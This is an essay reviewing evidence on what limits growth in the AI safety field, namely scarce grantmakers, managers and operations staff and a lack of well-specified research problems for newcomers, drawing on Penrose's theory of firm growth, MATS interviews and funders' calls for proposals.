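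Alexander also asked how the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a funder associated with Tallinn, manages with temporary evaluators. It recruits people who know the community, sometimes including Alexander, and within a month or two they direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and underfunded. If this works, he argued, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it does harm, SFF should stop.

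Muehlhauser replied that many of SFF's recipients were groups Coefficient was already happy to fund generously. He knew something unfavourable about a few of the others and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have decided differently. He also believed that SFF almost always chose among applications, whereas his new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking.

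*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), written by an evaluator who had taken part in three SFF rounds, supports both sides. He worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. Using temporary evaluators is therefore no substitute for careful investigation. But while he had struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, by 2025 there were more good ones than SFF could fund, even though other donors had more money than they could place.

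This is strong evidence for Alexander on one point, that donors who lack staff could give more through evaluators like SFF's, at least for established organisations. Temporary staff would be much less useful for finding founders, which can take longer than their appointment. One commenter suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. This would take little time and would help SFF avoid groups that Coefficient had turned down for good reason.

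### How many grantmakers a field needs

The commenter who projected 1,400 people in the field used this figure to question the shortage. With about 50 grantmakers, each would cover 28 people, or about three organisations if a typical one has ten staff. The commenter added that many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and need no grants, and that renewals for established groups such as MATS should be quick.

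The Coefficient grantmaker who thought 1,400 was too low said it was better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work in the field if funded. The grantmaker added that renewals could take longer than the commenter supposed, because grantmakers help grantees with plans and hiring. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that the existing ratio must matter, since if there were one grantmaker for every worker, some grantmakers should clearly do other work. The commenter also objected that, on some views, almost anyone could work in the field if funded, so the proposed comparison would be with nearly all of humanity.

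The grantmaker is right that the present headcount cannot settle the question. If a shortage of grantmakers keeps people out of the field, the shortage itself would keep the ratio of workers to grantmakers low. But the alternative requires a number that nobody has. The nearest figure is the estimate of about 2,000 research fellows trained in 2026, or 40 for each of 50 grantmakers. But many of the fellows will look for jobs at existing organisations, where one grant can pay for several people.

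It would be more useful to know how many proposals funders reject or leave waiting because nobody has time to assess them. Hazell saw this happen regularly, so Coefficient could presumably count these proposals.

### Looser standards and part-time reviewers

Other commenters wanted Coefficient to investigate grants less thoroughly. One had the impression that its grantmakers spent a lot of time forming their own detailed views before recommending a grant. Someone else replied that funders across the field already seemed to require less rigorous investigation than a year earlier. But a large bad grant can do more harm than leaving the money unspent. A third commenter thought the grant to OpenAI, worth $30 million in 2017 according to Forbes India, looked fairly terrible in hindsight, and concluded that AI grantmaking called for care.

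Several readers asked why Coefficient didn't hire the runners-up. Muehlhauser said it sometimes did, but that hiring rounds often ended with too few candidates who met its standard, and that managers' time was also scarce. One reader thought this was a poor reason to leave millions unspent, and another told him to hire more managers.

Whether the readers are right depends on how much supervision a weaker recruit needs. Suppose a manager moves $60 million a year. A strong recruit moves $30 million and takes 10% of the manager's time, while a weaker one moves $10 million and takes 20%. The strong recruit adds $24 million to the total, but the weaker one reduces it by $2 million. If the weaker recruit took only 10% of the manager's time, the total would rise by $4 million. Bergal's experience at the Long-Term Future Fund suggests that supervision can take a lot of time, though she was managing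 part-time staff with little training.

People who could supervise are also hard to find. Hazell told Alexander that Coefficient had little trouble attracting bright young applicants but had a much harder time finding people with perhaps six or more years' experience who could build and manage a team. A manager can review a researcher's work before it is shared but cannot check a grantmaker's judgement of a founder as quickly, so funders are slow to give new staff authority. Hazell thought Coefficient had probably also made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

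Alexander took Hazell to mean that grantmakers had to be senior, and complained that the advertisements didn't say so. Muehlhauser and Hazell both disagreed with that reading. Muehlhauser named four people, including Hazell, whom his team had hired early in their careers and who had moved a lot of money within 18 months. But he could take on only so many junior hires before he needed more managers. The shortage of grantmakers, like the shortage of researchers, is therefore partly a shortage of supervisors, and extra junior applicants do little to relieve it.

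Part-time outside reviewers might help with some of the work. One commenter called them the standard way to widen evaluation in other fields, but admitted that it might be hard to find AI specialists who were independent of the applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund's delays show that busy people can fall behind when they must answer a steady flow of applications. Part-timers seem better suited to small grants that they choose themselves. The 22 regrantors listed in Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, who each direct a small budget, have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 each. Full-time grantmakers move the least money per hour when they work on grants this small. Small grants also carry the fixed administrative cost that Habryka described, so a funder that used many part-timers would need more operations staff.

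### Who is making the claim

Most of the evidence for the shortage comes from funders who are recruiting. Muehlhauser's post was a job advertisement. Hazell had left Coefficient when he wrote his, but he was about to join another funder. 80,000 Hours relied largely on what funders told it. Its main donor is Coefficient, and a former Coefficient employee wrote its guide. Bergal had less to gain because she was leaving and describing her own failures, but she also invited readers to apply.

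Coefficient's decision to close a request for proposals is better evidence of a staff shortage than its job advertisements, because a funder with staff to spare would have had less reason to give up those applications. The decision shows that Coefficient had too few people for everything it wanted to do, but not that $30 million of good grants goes unmade for every missing recruit.

Coefficient's latest hiring round suggests that it was not held back by a lack of general interest in the work. Muehlhauser's team extended the deadline to 24 May 2026 because it had too few applications, but the eventual rejection email, which an angry applicant posted under Muehlhauser's article, mentioned more than 1,500 applications for the grantmaker and senior generalist posts. Candidates had stood out for their earlier involvement in AI safety, biosecurity or related fields, the quality of their project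 proposals and their careful reasoning about uncertainty. The email did not mention how many people Coefficient had hired.

Applicants have had some new places to apply since the summer. In August, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for the company's Tinker service to people doing safety research on open-weight models. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a request for proposals run with the funder Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. The two funders planned to make most grants between $100,000 and $2 million, with a final decision within eight weeks. The call closed on 23 October. Its budget was only about 1% of what Coefficient plans to give this year, but it was meant for people who already had their own plan.

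## Employers: how fast organisations can take on staff

An organisation that receives a grant to hire staff must still find candidates, choose between them, teach the new people how it works and give each of them a manager. If it can't do all of this within the year, it will have money left over.

### Four managers and twenty staff

Suppose an organisation has a director and four managers, who can each supervise six people. Six is an invented number, near the bottom of the range of five to ten given by a co-author of MATS's 2024 study. If 20 of the 24 places are filled, the organisation can take on four more people, even if its budget would pay for forty. To take on a fifth, it would need another manager. The existing managers could instead supervise eight people each, making 32 places, but each person would then get a quarter less of their manager's time.

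New managers take time to reach the point where they can look after six people. Suppose that each can look after only two in the first year, and that training each new manager takes time in which an existing manager could have looked after three. Each appointment then reduces the organisation's places by one in the first year and adds six from the second. The table leaves out the director and assumes that the organisation appoints no more managers in the second year.

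| New managers in year one | Other recruits in year one | Recruits possible in year two | Staff after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 28 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 35 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 42 |
| 4 | 0 | 28 | 56 |

The organisation has 28 staff after the first year in every row, because each new manager takes the place of one other recruit. A funder who looked only at headcount would see no difference between hiring four researchers and hiring two researchers and two managers, although growth then stops if all four are researchers. The bottom row is too optimistic because it assumes that the organisation can find four good managers at once, that the director can look after eight, and that 28 people who arrive in the same year need no more attention than settled staff.

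Filling a single place also takes time. Generalists run operations, programmes or teams instead of doing research. Weronika Zurek's 2026 review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, cites anecdotal reports that many openings for them attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. If an employer spends ten minutes on each of 300 applications and an hour on each of 30 work tests, and two people each spend an hour and a half on each of ten interviews, the round takes 50 + 30 + 30 = 110 hours. That is nearly three weeks of one person's work, and the round may still end without a hire. Four different jobs would need four rounds, or about eleven weeks of work, much of it done by the people who manage the existing staff.

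Hiring mistakes slow growth for the same reason. If one of the four recruits proves unsuitable and the organisation takes a year to replace them, it loses a quarter of that year's growth as well as the salary it paid.

### Penrose's theory of growth

The economist Edith Penrose gave a general account of this limit in her 1959 book *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*. Langlois's *Edith Penrose* (2024) traces her ideas to the summer of 1954, which she spent inside the Hercules Powder Company, a large American chemical company.

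*50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach* (Mahoney, 2009) sets out Penrose's argument that the number of managers a firm already has limits how many new ones it can absorb in a given period. Managers are useful because they know the firm and have experience of working with one another, and a firm can't hire outsiders who already have that experience. New managers gain it only by working alongside existing ones, who have to spend time greeting and teaching them. A firm that expands faster than its people can learn to work together becomes less efficient.

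The limit is on how fast the firm can grow, not on its eventual size. Once the newcomers have settled in, the existing managers have time to spare again and the firm can take on more people. This is why hiring a new manager in the example doesn't at first let the organisation take on more staff, whatever the salary.

The resulting prediction, which economists call the Penrose effect, is that a firm that grows fast in one period will grow more slowly in the next. Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson (2007), in *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*, tested this on 6,433 Swedish firms that had grown between 1987 and 1996, and found that past growth through hiring held back later hiring. Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*, found the same effect in 144,705 Dutch firms between 2011 and 2019. A firm that grew ten percentage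 points faster than usual in one year tended to grow about four points more slowly in the next. The slowdown was about five points in firms below the median size of 11 employees and three points in larger ones.

Neither study measured managers' time, and growth could slow for other reasons. A firm that hires everyone it needs in one year will hire fewer people the next, even if its managers have time to spare. Firms also take the easiest opportunities first and then have to look further afield, which Lockett and colleagues thought was arguably a more important cause than the work of absorbing new managers. They also cited the economist Paul Geroski, who argued that the costs of absorbing new people can't be very high because they leave so little trace in firms' growth rates. The studies are good evidence that fast growth rarely continues at the same pace, but weak evidence that a lack of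 experienced managers slows it.

The theory might still apply particularly well to AI safety. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (Tan and Mahoney, 2005) found the effect among Japanese companies expanding in the United States, in industries that relied heavily on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. These industries were also highly unionised and globalised, so tacit knowledge may not fully explain the effect. Zurek says that fieldbuilding, the work of recruiting, training and connecting people in AI safety, needs a lot of tacit knowledge that nobody can pick up in another field or a reading group.

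Small nonprofits differ from Penrose's firms in other ways. She had 1950s manufacturers in mind and assumed they would never run out of opportunities to expand. A nonprofit can expand only if somebody funds it, so its managers may have time to oversee growth but no money to pay for it. The Swedish and Dutch studies covered commercial firms and left out surviving firms with fewer than 20 staff in the final year, so a research group that stayed at 12 people for a decade would not appear in either.

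The managers Penrose describes also regain their time only if the people they train stay, or at least leave a record of what they learned. Someone at a six-year-old AI safety organisation found no account of how it had made its decisions, and had to piece the history together by contacting former staff. When people leave without recording what they know, managers spend the same hours again training each replacement. If one of the four managers in the example resigned, the other three would have room for only 18 of the 20 staff.

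The theory therefore probably fits organisations of 20 or more people better than very small ones, which matches the pattern in MATS's 2024 interviews.

### How fast teams have grown

Some funders have expanded much faster than one might expect from Penrose's argument. Zurek reports that Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and that Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period. That meant one and a half newcomers for each experienced grantmaker at Longview, and two at Coefficient. By comparison, the field's headcount grew by about 40% a year between McAleese's counts of 2022 and 2025.

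Zurek suspects funders could not grow much faster than this without losing quality. She calls this a guess, since neither funder has said it was near a limit. Testing it would require knowing whether the new grantmakers' decisions were as good as their colleagues', which the figures don't show.

Small teams can also grow at rates that larger ones would find very hard to match. Longview's growth of 150% meant hiring six people, who might need one more manager between them. An organisation of 40 growing at the same rate would have to hire 60 people, and at six people to a manager it would need ten new managers as well.

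### The jobs that employers struggle to fill

In 2026 two professionals who were trying to move into AI safety asked roughly 20 organisations in the field how they hired generalists. Before publishing their first findings, they held seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written answer. Most replies came from organisations working on fieldbuilding or governance. The interviewers described their findings as directional and admitted that their own difficulties in entering the field made them more likely to see a problem.

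The evidence of a shortage is strongest for senior operations staff. They could be an organisation's head of operations or chief of staff, and they know how to set up the recruitment, finance and management systems that a growing team needs. Zurek argues that one good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers, and that leaving the post empty can stop it growing. Her evidence includes five unpublished interviews she conducted with senior operations professionals and several forum posts about failed searches. She also reports anecdotally that employers want experienced people committed to the mission, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who don't share the mission.

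The people interviewed in 2026 broadly agreed that experience, rather than motivation, was scarce. One of them, who matches candidates with jobs, said that about half of the roles filled in a year were close to operations. This shows demand but not a shortage, because the roles were filled. The leader of a small, established research organisation said that operations hiring was no longer one of its main problems, because it had found the right person through a personal referral. An organisation without a good network to supply referrals may go on searching.

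Employers disagreed about how much a newcomer needs to know about AI safety. Several thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough within weeks to work in the field, but that professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired somebody with no background in AI safety to deal with outside institutions, and reported a large, quick improvement. However, one person thought that even a strong project manager would struggle as a research manager without research knowledge, while another thought seniority mattered more.

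Part of the disagreement comes from grouping very different jobs together. Zurek says that organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but that running a programme takes more knowledge of it. Her own move from organising an EA community to fieldbuilding took a six-month fellowship with a mentor, even though her previous work was closer to the new job than most people's would be.

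Zurek also wrote that there are almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside the field. When a reader questioned this, she explained that such people exist but that employers don't know where to find them, since "fieldbuilding" rarely appears in a job title. Another reader still disagreed, citing the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation more than a century old with about four million members and chapters in every state, and labour, religious and health movements that employ tens of thousands of organisers. On either account, employers are short of fieldbuilders partly because they haven't found the ones who exist. A recruiter could spend a few weeks approaching organisers from these movements to find out how many would be interested, though not how well they would do the job.

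Filling these posts from inside has drawbacks. Researchers sometimes become managers out of duty, and one person interviewed in 2026 described operations staff with no operations background whose work others had to correct. In the management example, promoting a researcher avoids a hiring round and frees one of the 24 places, but the organisation loses some research and may not gain a good manager.

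A shortage of leaders is also hard to measure, because when a researcher reluctantly takes over, the vacancy disappears and outsiders see nothing wrong. Zurek has heard of a few organisations that spent a long time searching for a leader, and suspects that the field needs more leaders. In a 2024 survey at the Meta Coordination Forum, respondents expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit for across effective altruism. The survey did not cover AI safety separately, so Zurek doesn't treat it as proof of a shortage there.

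### Larger organisations or new ones

The field can add jobs by enlarging existing organisations or by founding new ones. If it is mainly short of senior operations staff, enlarging existing organisations has the advantage of requiring fewer of them. Suppose every organisation needs one head of operations, who can serve up to 50 people. A hundred staff would need two heads of operations if they worked in two organisations of 50, but ten if they were spread across ten organisations, unless the smaller organisations shared.

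If a shortage of experienced managers limits growth, the case for starting new organisations is stronger. Penrose's limit applies to each organisation separately, so ten small groups can each absorb a few people in a year, while one large group would struggle to absorb the same total. A founder can also manage the first few recruits and work on a problem that existing organisations have ignored.

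How many places a new organisation adds depends on whether its founder was already managing staff in the field. If one of the four managers in the example leaves to found a group and manages six people there, the old organisation's places fall from 24 to 18, and the total doesn't rise until it finds a replacement. A founder who wasn't managing anybody adds six places immediately. The case for more founders is therefore strongest when they come from outside the field or from jobs with no staff to supervise.

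Zurek gives several reasons why too few such people may come forward. In most industries, running an organisation brings more pay and status than working in it, but AI safety often rewards researchers at least as well as leaders, even though leaders take on more risk. People who work on reducing risk may also be unusually reluctant to take risks themselves. Incubators and funders look for founders with credibility, which newcomers mostly gain through research fellowships. These fellowships select for research ability, so an ordinary researcher who would be good at building an organisation may never get as far as seeking funding.

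These reasons are plausible, but they don't establish that founders are scarce. Zurek says she found no solid evidence of a shortage, because everything she read on the subject relied on anecdote or on reasoning from vague information. She knew of no incubator that had reported a lack of promising founders. She estimated that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a handful achieve much. She thought the field could probably use more founders, but that it might equally have enough of them and too little support for them.

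MATS's alumni figures suggest that the supply of founders is not tiny. According to Zurek, MATS reports that 10% of its participants from before 2025 went on to found an AI safety organisation. MATS has trained only a few hundred people, so that is a few dozen founders at most, and some of them probably founded organisations together. MATS is also more selective than most fellowships, so one can't expect 10% of all fellows to found an organisation.

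Muehlhauser, who has looked for founders for Coefficient, does consider them scarce. His experience is more direct than Zurek's, but he was looking for people who could carry out particular projects his team wanted, and someone who fits none of those projects may still be a capable founder. Incubators could provide better evidence by publishing how many applicants they would have accepted with more places and money.

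Even if good founders are plentiful, many new organisations will fail, and their staff will need jobs elsewhere. Founding more organisations without adding grantmakers could also just mean a longer wait for funding.

An organisation can also grow by taking over a team that already has a manager. This adds no places to the field at first, though it may give the combined group more room to grow later. The Swedish study found that buying other firms seemed to help a company's later hiring. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found that the Dutch firms hired more slowly in the year after a purchase and benefited only two to four years later. The first-year slowdown was greater in small and young firms, and most AI safety organisations are small and young.

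### Companies, governments and universities

Nonprofits are only some of the field's employers. 80,000 Hours thought in 2018 that universities, policy organisations and relevant companies could absorb far more people than effective altruism nonprofits could. It did not estimate how many, and the field has changed a great deal since.

AI companies avoid some of the limits on nonprofits. They can pay for safety staff without a grant, and they already have recruiters, payroll and experienced engineering managers. But they may have headcount rules, which fix the number of posts in each team. A manager with money, a good candidate and time to supervise must then wait for senior management to approve another post. Some of the large organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 were in this position.

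The jobs that companies do open may not suit people leaving a research fellowship. Zurek cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company positions on 80,000 Hours' job board required skills in information security, for which the field has very few training programmes. Companies can also reduce the number of jobs available elsewhere by hiring managers from nonprofits. A nonprofit that loses a manager has to find a replacement before it can grow, and perhaps before it can look after its current staff properly.

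Government jobs come with restrictions that philanthropic funding can't remove. Some require citizenship, a security clearance, or a degree in law or policy, and many require people to live in Washington or Brussels. The number of government posts therefore overstates how many of the field's newcomers could take one. Zurek found almost no public, up-to-date information about what governance employers need.

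University professors already train people as part of their job, and one with a grant can often take on a doctoral student without a new management structure. But the student usually has to work on something the professor knows how to supervise and other academics will accept as research. The number of places universities can add therefore depends partly on how much AI safety work meets both conditions.

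## Research problems: whether newcomers lack work that can be handed to them

A professor can supervise a doctoral student in AI safety only if there is a problem that the student can start on and an examiner can judge. Some people think the whole field absorbs few newcomers because few of its problems are clear enough for a new person to understand, make progress on and get credit for. If they are right, extra mentors, grantmakers and managers would help less than a better account of what newcomers should work on.

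### The tangled questions of 2017

Carrick Flynn made an early case for this view in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017). He argued that the questions in AI strategy, the study of how humanity can best handle the arrival of advanced AI, were so tangled and poorly defined that most people who wanted to help, even extremely talented ones, could not yet contribute directly. Flynn had been the main recruiter at FHI, the Oxford research centre, for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme.

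Flynn called the area "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not settled its main concepts, questions or methods. Ben Garfinkel, who later directed GovAI, gave Flynn the example of asking how AI could plausibly develop and how the policy implications of those paths differ. Anyone who starts on this question must first decide what makes two scenarios different. Garfinkel noted that well-known thinkers with rival views of the future had struggled even to explain them to one another, because terms such as "recursive self-improvement" were so vague.

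Flynn coined the term "disentanglement research" for the work of turning such a question into ones that other people can answer. For Garfinkel's question, the result might be a list of distinct scenarios. A lawyer or an economist could then study whether one policy would help in one scenario, without first having to work out the scenarios. Flynn thought that such progress could create jobs for dozens or hundreds of other people.

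Few people seemed able to do it. Flynn had tried and failed, and had watched more capable people struggle. As far as he could tell, the only good sign that someone had the skill was that they had already used it successfully, which made recruitment very hard. He admitted that his best advice on how to proceed was to "do magic", but he encouraged readers to pick a difficult question and try it.

Readers of Flynn's draft disagreed about how much of this research the field needed. Some thought that plenty of well-defined questions were still unanswered and that answering them might do more good than producing new ones. One commenter objected to Flynn's conclusion that most policy work should wait, arguing that other groups would make proposals in the meantime and gain influence, so a delay could do as much harm as a flawed recommendation. If the commenter was right, newcomers could have done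 useful policy work before anyone had untangled the larger questions.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours adopted Flynn's term, listing strategy researchers who could do disentanglement research among the specific people that AI work lacked. In 2021 a career profile, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, still listed this as a need because nobody had formalised the key questions. Flynn has since marked his post "No longer endorsed". The post is good evidence of how a recruiter saw the problem in 2017, but not of what Flynn thinks now.

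### Why a vague problem takes more of a mentor's time

Technical research offers many clearer problems. One is to test how well a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, can detect when the model is about to do something harmful. A newcomer can build a probe, run it on examples where the answer is known and count how many it gets right. The mentor can check the count weekly and suggest what to try next.

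The mentor must also help decide what would count as an answer to Garfinkel's question. If the newcomer has produced nothing after a month, the mentor can't easily tell whether the question was too hard or the newcomer was unsuited to it. An employer who reads the finished essay will have the same difficulty. A vague problem therefore takes more supervision and gives the mentor less to put in a reference.

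Suppose a mentor has six hours a week for supervision, and a newcomer needs three of them on a vague problem but only one on a clear problem. The mentor can supervise two people on vague problems or six on clear ones. If it takes the mentor 60 hours to turn a vague problem into a clear one, and each newcomer stays for ten weeks, the mentor saves 20 hours per newcomer and recovers the 60 hours with the third. Someone who expects to use the problem only once has no reason to spend the 60 hours, even if 30 newcomers elsewhere would benefit. This is an argument for paying people to write clear problems for others to use.

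### Lists of open questions

Technical researchers already had one such list when Flynn wrote. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five problems in terms that machine learning researchers already used. One was how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase that nobody had told it to avoid. Flynn's diagnosis therefore applied more to strategy and policy than to the field as a whole.

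Michael Aird argued in *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* (MichaelA, 2021) that by 2021 a lack of open questions was no longer the problem. He pointed to a central directory that listed a very large number of them. Many were probably unimportant or already answered, but he was fairly sure that a substantial fraction were worth working on. He thought organisations and funders would gladly pay people to do this work if they could trust them to do it well without much training or vetting, but that they held back when someone was inexperienced, had chosen a less important question or was hard to assess.

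This looks like a direct answer to Flynn, but Aird's description of newcomers' experience partly supports him. They struggled to find a question that was worth answering and suited to them, to divide it into parts, and to find earlier work on it. The collections of questions often gave them little help with this, and rarely explained what a good answer would change. A directory with hundreds of titles gives newcomers topics to choose from, but leaves them to do much of the disentangling.

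One-to-one advice could fill the gap, but Aird thought it took more of senior people's time than was ideal. He suggested that many of them would be willing to add short comments to a shared list on how important a question seemed and who might be suited to it. Half an hour of commenting could help everyone who reads the list, whereas a half-hour call helps one person. Aird acknowledged that not having surveyed or interviewed either group was a weakness of his analysis.

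A reader of Aird's post argued that funders mainly lacked good projects with capable teams, and advised newcomers to spend less time thinking up projects and more time assembling teams and making detailed plans. Aird replied that vetting was still one of the main constraints. He added that sometimes a newcomer working alone does an impressive job and convinces an organisation that they are probably worth hiring, but the organisation has no money or no manager for them. A lack of research problems can't explain such cases, though Aird did not say how often they happen.

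### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

A clearly stated problem is most useful to someone who is good at carrying out research that others have planned. In their 2024 interviews for MATS, yams and colleagues found it helpful to distinguish three types of people in technical AI safety:

- Connectors link theory with experiments and start new research agendas. They choose experiments according to their own ideas about how AI works, and often need a long time before they produce anything useful. Paul Christiano and Alex Turner are examples.
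- Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. They may begin with a topic simply because someone told them it was useful, and become more selective with experience. Ethan Perez is the main example.
- Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are better at managing people, running projects and communicating. Most organisations that train newcomers rely on them, including MATS.

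Few people fit only one type, and experienced researchers are often hard to classify. In 2024, employers' needs were as follows.

| Where the work takes place | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
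| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

These answers are evidence against a general lack of problems in experimental work. Safety teams at AI companies had a large backlog of experiments they wanted to run. Founders of small organisations usually had plenty of ideas, so these organisations wanted people to pursue those ideas and had little use for a second Connector.

But some of the backlog was not ready for a beginner. It included questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments, and the companies particularly wanted experienced Iterators who could design a series of experiments themselves. Their teams also needed people who could navigate a very large codebase. A company can therefore have more work than its staff can do but little to give a recent graduate.

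A commenter expected extra people to become less useful once about 100 were working on one research direction, because the first 100 would already have made the easier discoveries. One of the report's authors thought the number was a few orders of magnitude higher. Even two orders of magnitude would mean 10,000 people, several times as many as work in the whole field. The author gave this estimate in a quick reply, and the interviews did not test it.

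Low demand for Connectors doesn't show that the field has enough agendas either. Another commenter said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A new Connector may found an organisation and then hire Iterators, as Flynn hoped people good at disentanglement would. The 2024 report deliberately said little about who should found organisations, so its rankings leave out the main way a new agenda creates jobs.

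Many people offered new agendas, but employers and funders lacked ones that they had good reason to believe in. MATS received many applications from would-be Connectors, and funders of independent research told it that they would rather see proposals in a few established directions than many speculative new ones. One interviewee said there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. Identifying credible agendas takes the time of the same few experts who are already short of it. Experts usually needed several weeks of conversation to recognise a promising Connector, whereas an employer can learn much of what it wants to know about an Iterator from a coding test or a record of finished projects.

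In late 2025, employers still mostly wanted Iterators, according to MATS's second set of interviews. But most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the routine experiments. In 2024, interviewees had not agreed on how their needs would change. MATS also said that training people to set agendas might already do more good than training more people to work on existing ones.

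MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked how well the 2024 report had held up. Its impression was that the three types still made sense, but that AI companies now wanted something closer to a mixture of Connector and Iterator. If the employers' forecast is right, they will get through their backlog faster, and Flynn's diagnosis will fit technical research better than it does now.

### Problems with money attached

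Some funders now publish detailed lists of problems and offer to pay people to work on them. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) described 21 areas of technical research, including using probes to monitor models. For each area, it suggested projects and explained what a proposal should contain. The foundation expected to spend about $40 million over five months and invited applications even from people who had barely thought about the topics. Applicants first sent in just 300 words.

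This makes it hard to argue that technical AI safety had no clearly stated problems in 2025. However, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had favoured areas its evaluators knew and had not tried to list the most important ones. It was especially keen on eight of the 21 areas and set a high bar for three, including conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning systems much more capable than people. It considered the risks from powerful AI extremely difficult to reason about well. Grants for the areas closest to disentanglement research were therefore among the hardest to get.

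The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) chose topics differently for the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 that offers up to £1 million per project. According to *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the institute deliberately picked areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. The agenda covers subjects such as information theory, in which many researchers have never worked on AI safety.

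UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5%. During the first round, new partners raised the fund from just over £15 million to £27 million, which averages £450,000 per project. Some of the money came from AI companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. At the same average, the original £15 million would have paid for only about 33 projects, so the institute seems to have found more proposals it wanted to fund than it could at first afford.

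Many applicants needed no research training. The projects UK AISI chose to describe include one by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Researchers like them can supervise their own students, so they may need little from the field beyond a clear statement of the problem. The figures are much weaker evidence about beginners, who would also need someone to teach them how to do research.

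Each shortlisted team, even an experienced one, was to spend four weeks improving its application with a research sponsor, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. If each sponsor gave two hours a week to a team, the 101 shortlisted teams would have taken 808 hours of sponsors' time, or about 13 hours for each funded project. That is less than the roughly 20 hours a MATS mentor typically spends with one fellow, and it may have led to several years' work by a whole team. Publishing an agenda therefore still left a need for expert time, but probably let each hour of it lead to more research.

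Another of the institute's programmes, which funded work on making society more resilient to AI, was about as selective. It received over 300 applications and made 20 awards of up to £200,000 (UK AISI, *Strengthening AI resilience*).

UK AISI closed applications to the Alignment Project after the first round and expected to reopen them in summer 2026, according to its *Our priority research areas*. Anyone can still read the agenda and start work between rounds, but a team that needs salaries must wait or look for other funding. People who want to work on AI governance lost one source of funding for their own projects when Coefficient closed its call for proposals.

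### Whether the clear problems are the important ones

A field that wants to absorb more people can choose problems that are easier to hand out, but these may not be the problems that matter most. John Wentworth, a critic of mainstream alignment research, believes most of the field has already made this mistake. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), he compares the field's researchers to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

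Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months studying how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when people have no other way to check. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right. He gets small but visible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. The funders can see that he is making progress, but not whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people like Bob.

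He also thinks that many newcomers turn away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing it properly, and find a justification afterwards. He blames recruitment through effective altruism's university groups, which he says mainly attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. In his view, progress on the central problems takes roughly the skill of a postdoctoral researcher in physics, and no short course can replace years of technical study. If he is right, better descriptions alone would not make these problems suitable for beginners.

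Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had made a related complaint in *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*. He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point spread rapidly to many new tasks, while the training that made it behave well will fail to keep up. He went through about a dozen research plans and thought most would not deal with this problem even if they succeeded. For example, he argued that nobody knew how to keep such a system aimed at even a simple goal, such as making diamonds, and that a plan to make it truthful assumed someone already could.

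Soares wrote that he would start to feel hopeful if 200 people were pursuing 100 largely unrelated agendas aimed at the central problem, even if he doubted each one. If each agenda had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, compared with about 4% for only four agendas. On this view, the field needs many more Connectors working on the kind of new agenda for which Open Philanthropy set a high bar.

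Neither Wentworth nor Soares showed that the rest of the field is wrong. Wentworth assumed that most researchers were working on the wrong things, and accepted that easy problems could in principle be the right ones. Soares warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans, and was pleasantly surprised by how many had at least some bearing on the central problem. He also endorsed work on interpreting models' internal activity, though he thought its researchers were aiming too low.

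One reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that much of what he criticised was a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Another found his explanation of why people avoid hard problems insightful, but thought that researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without working directly on the central problem.

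The disagreement is mainly about whether results from today's AI systems will still apply to much more capable ones. If so, Bob's work is useful and the field can give thousands of people something worthwhile to do. Otherwise, it could employ all of them and still be short of work on the problem Soares worries about. More experiments may not resolve this, because Soares doesn't expect much further warning before the methods fail.

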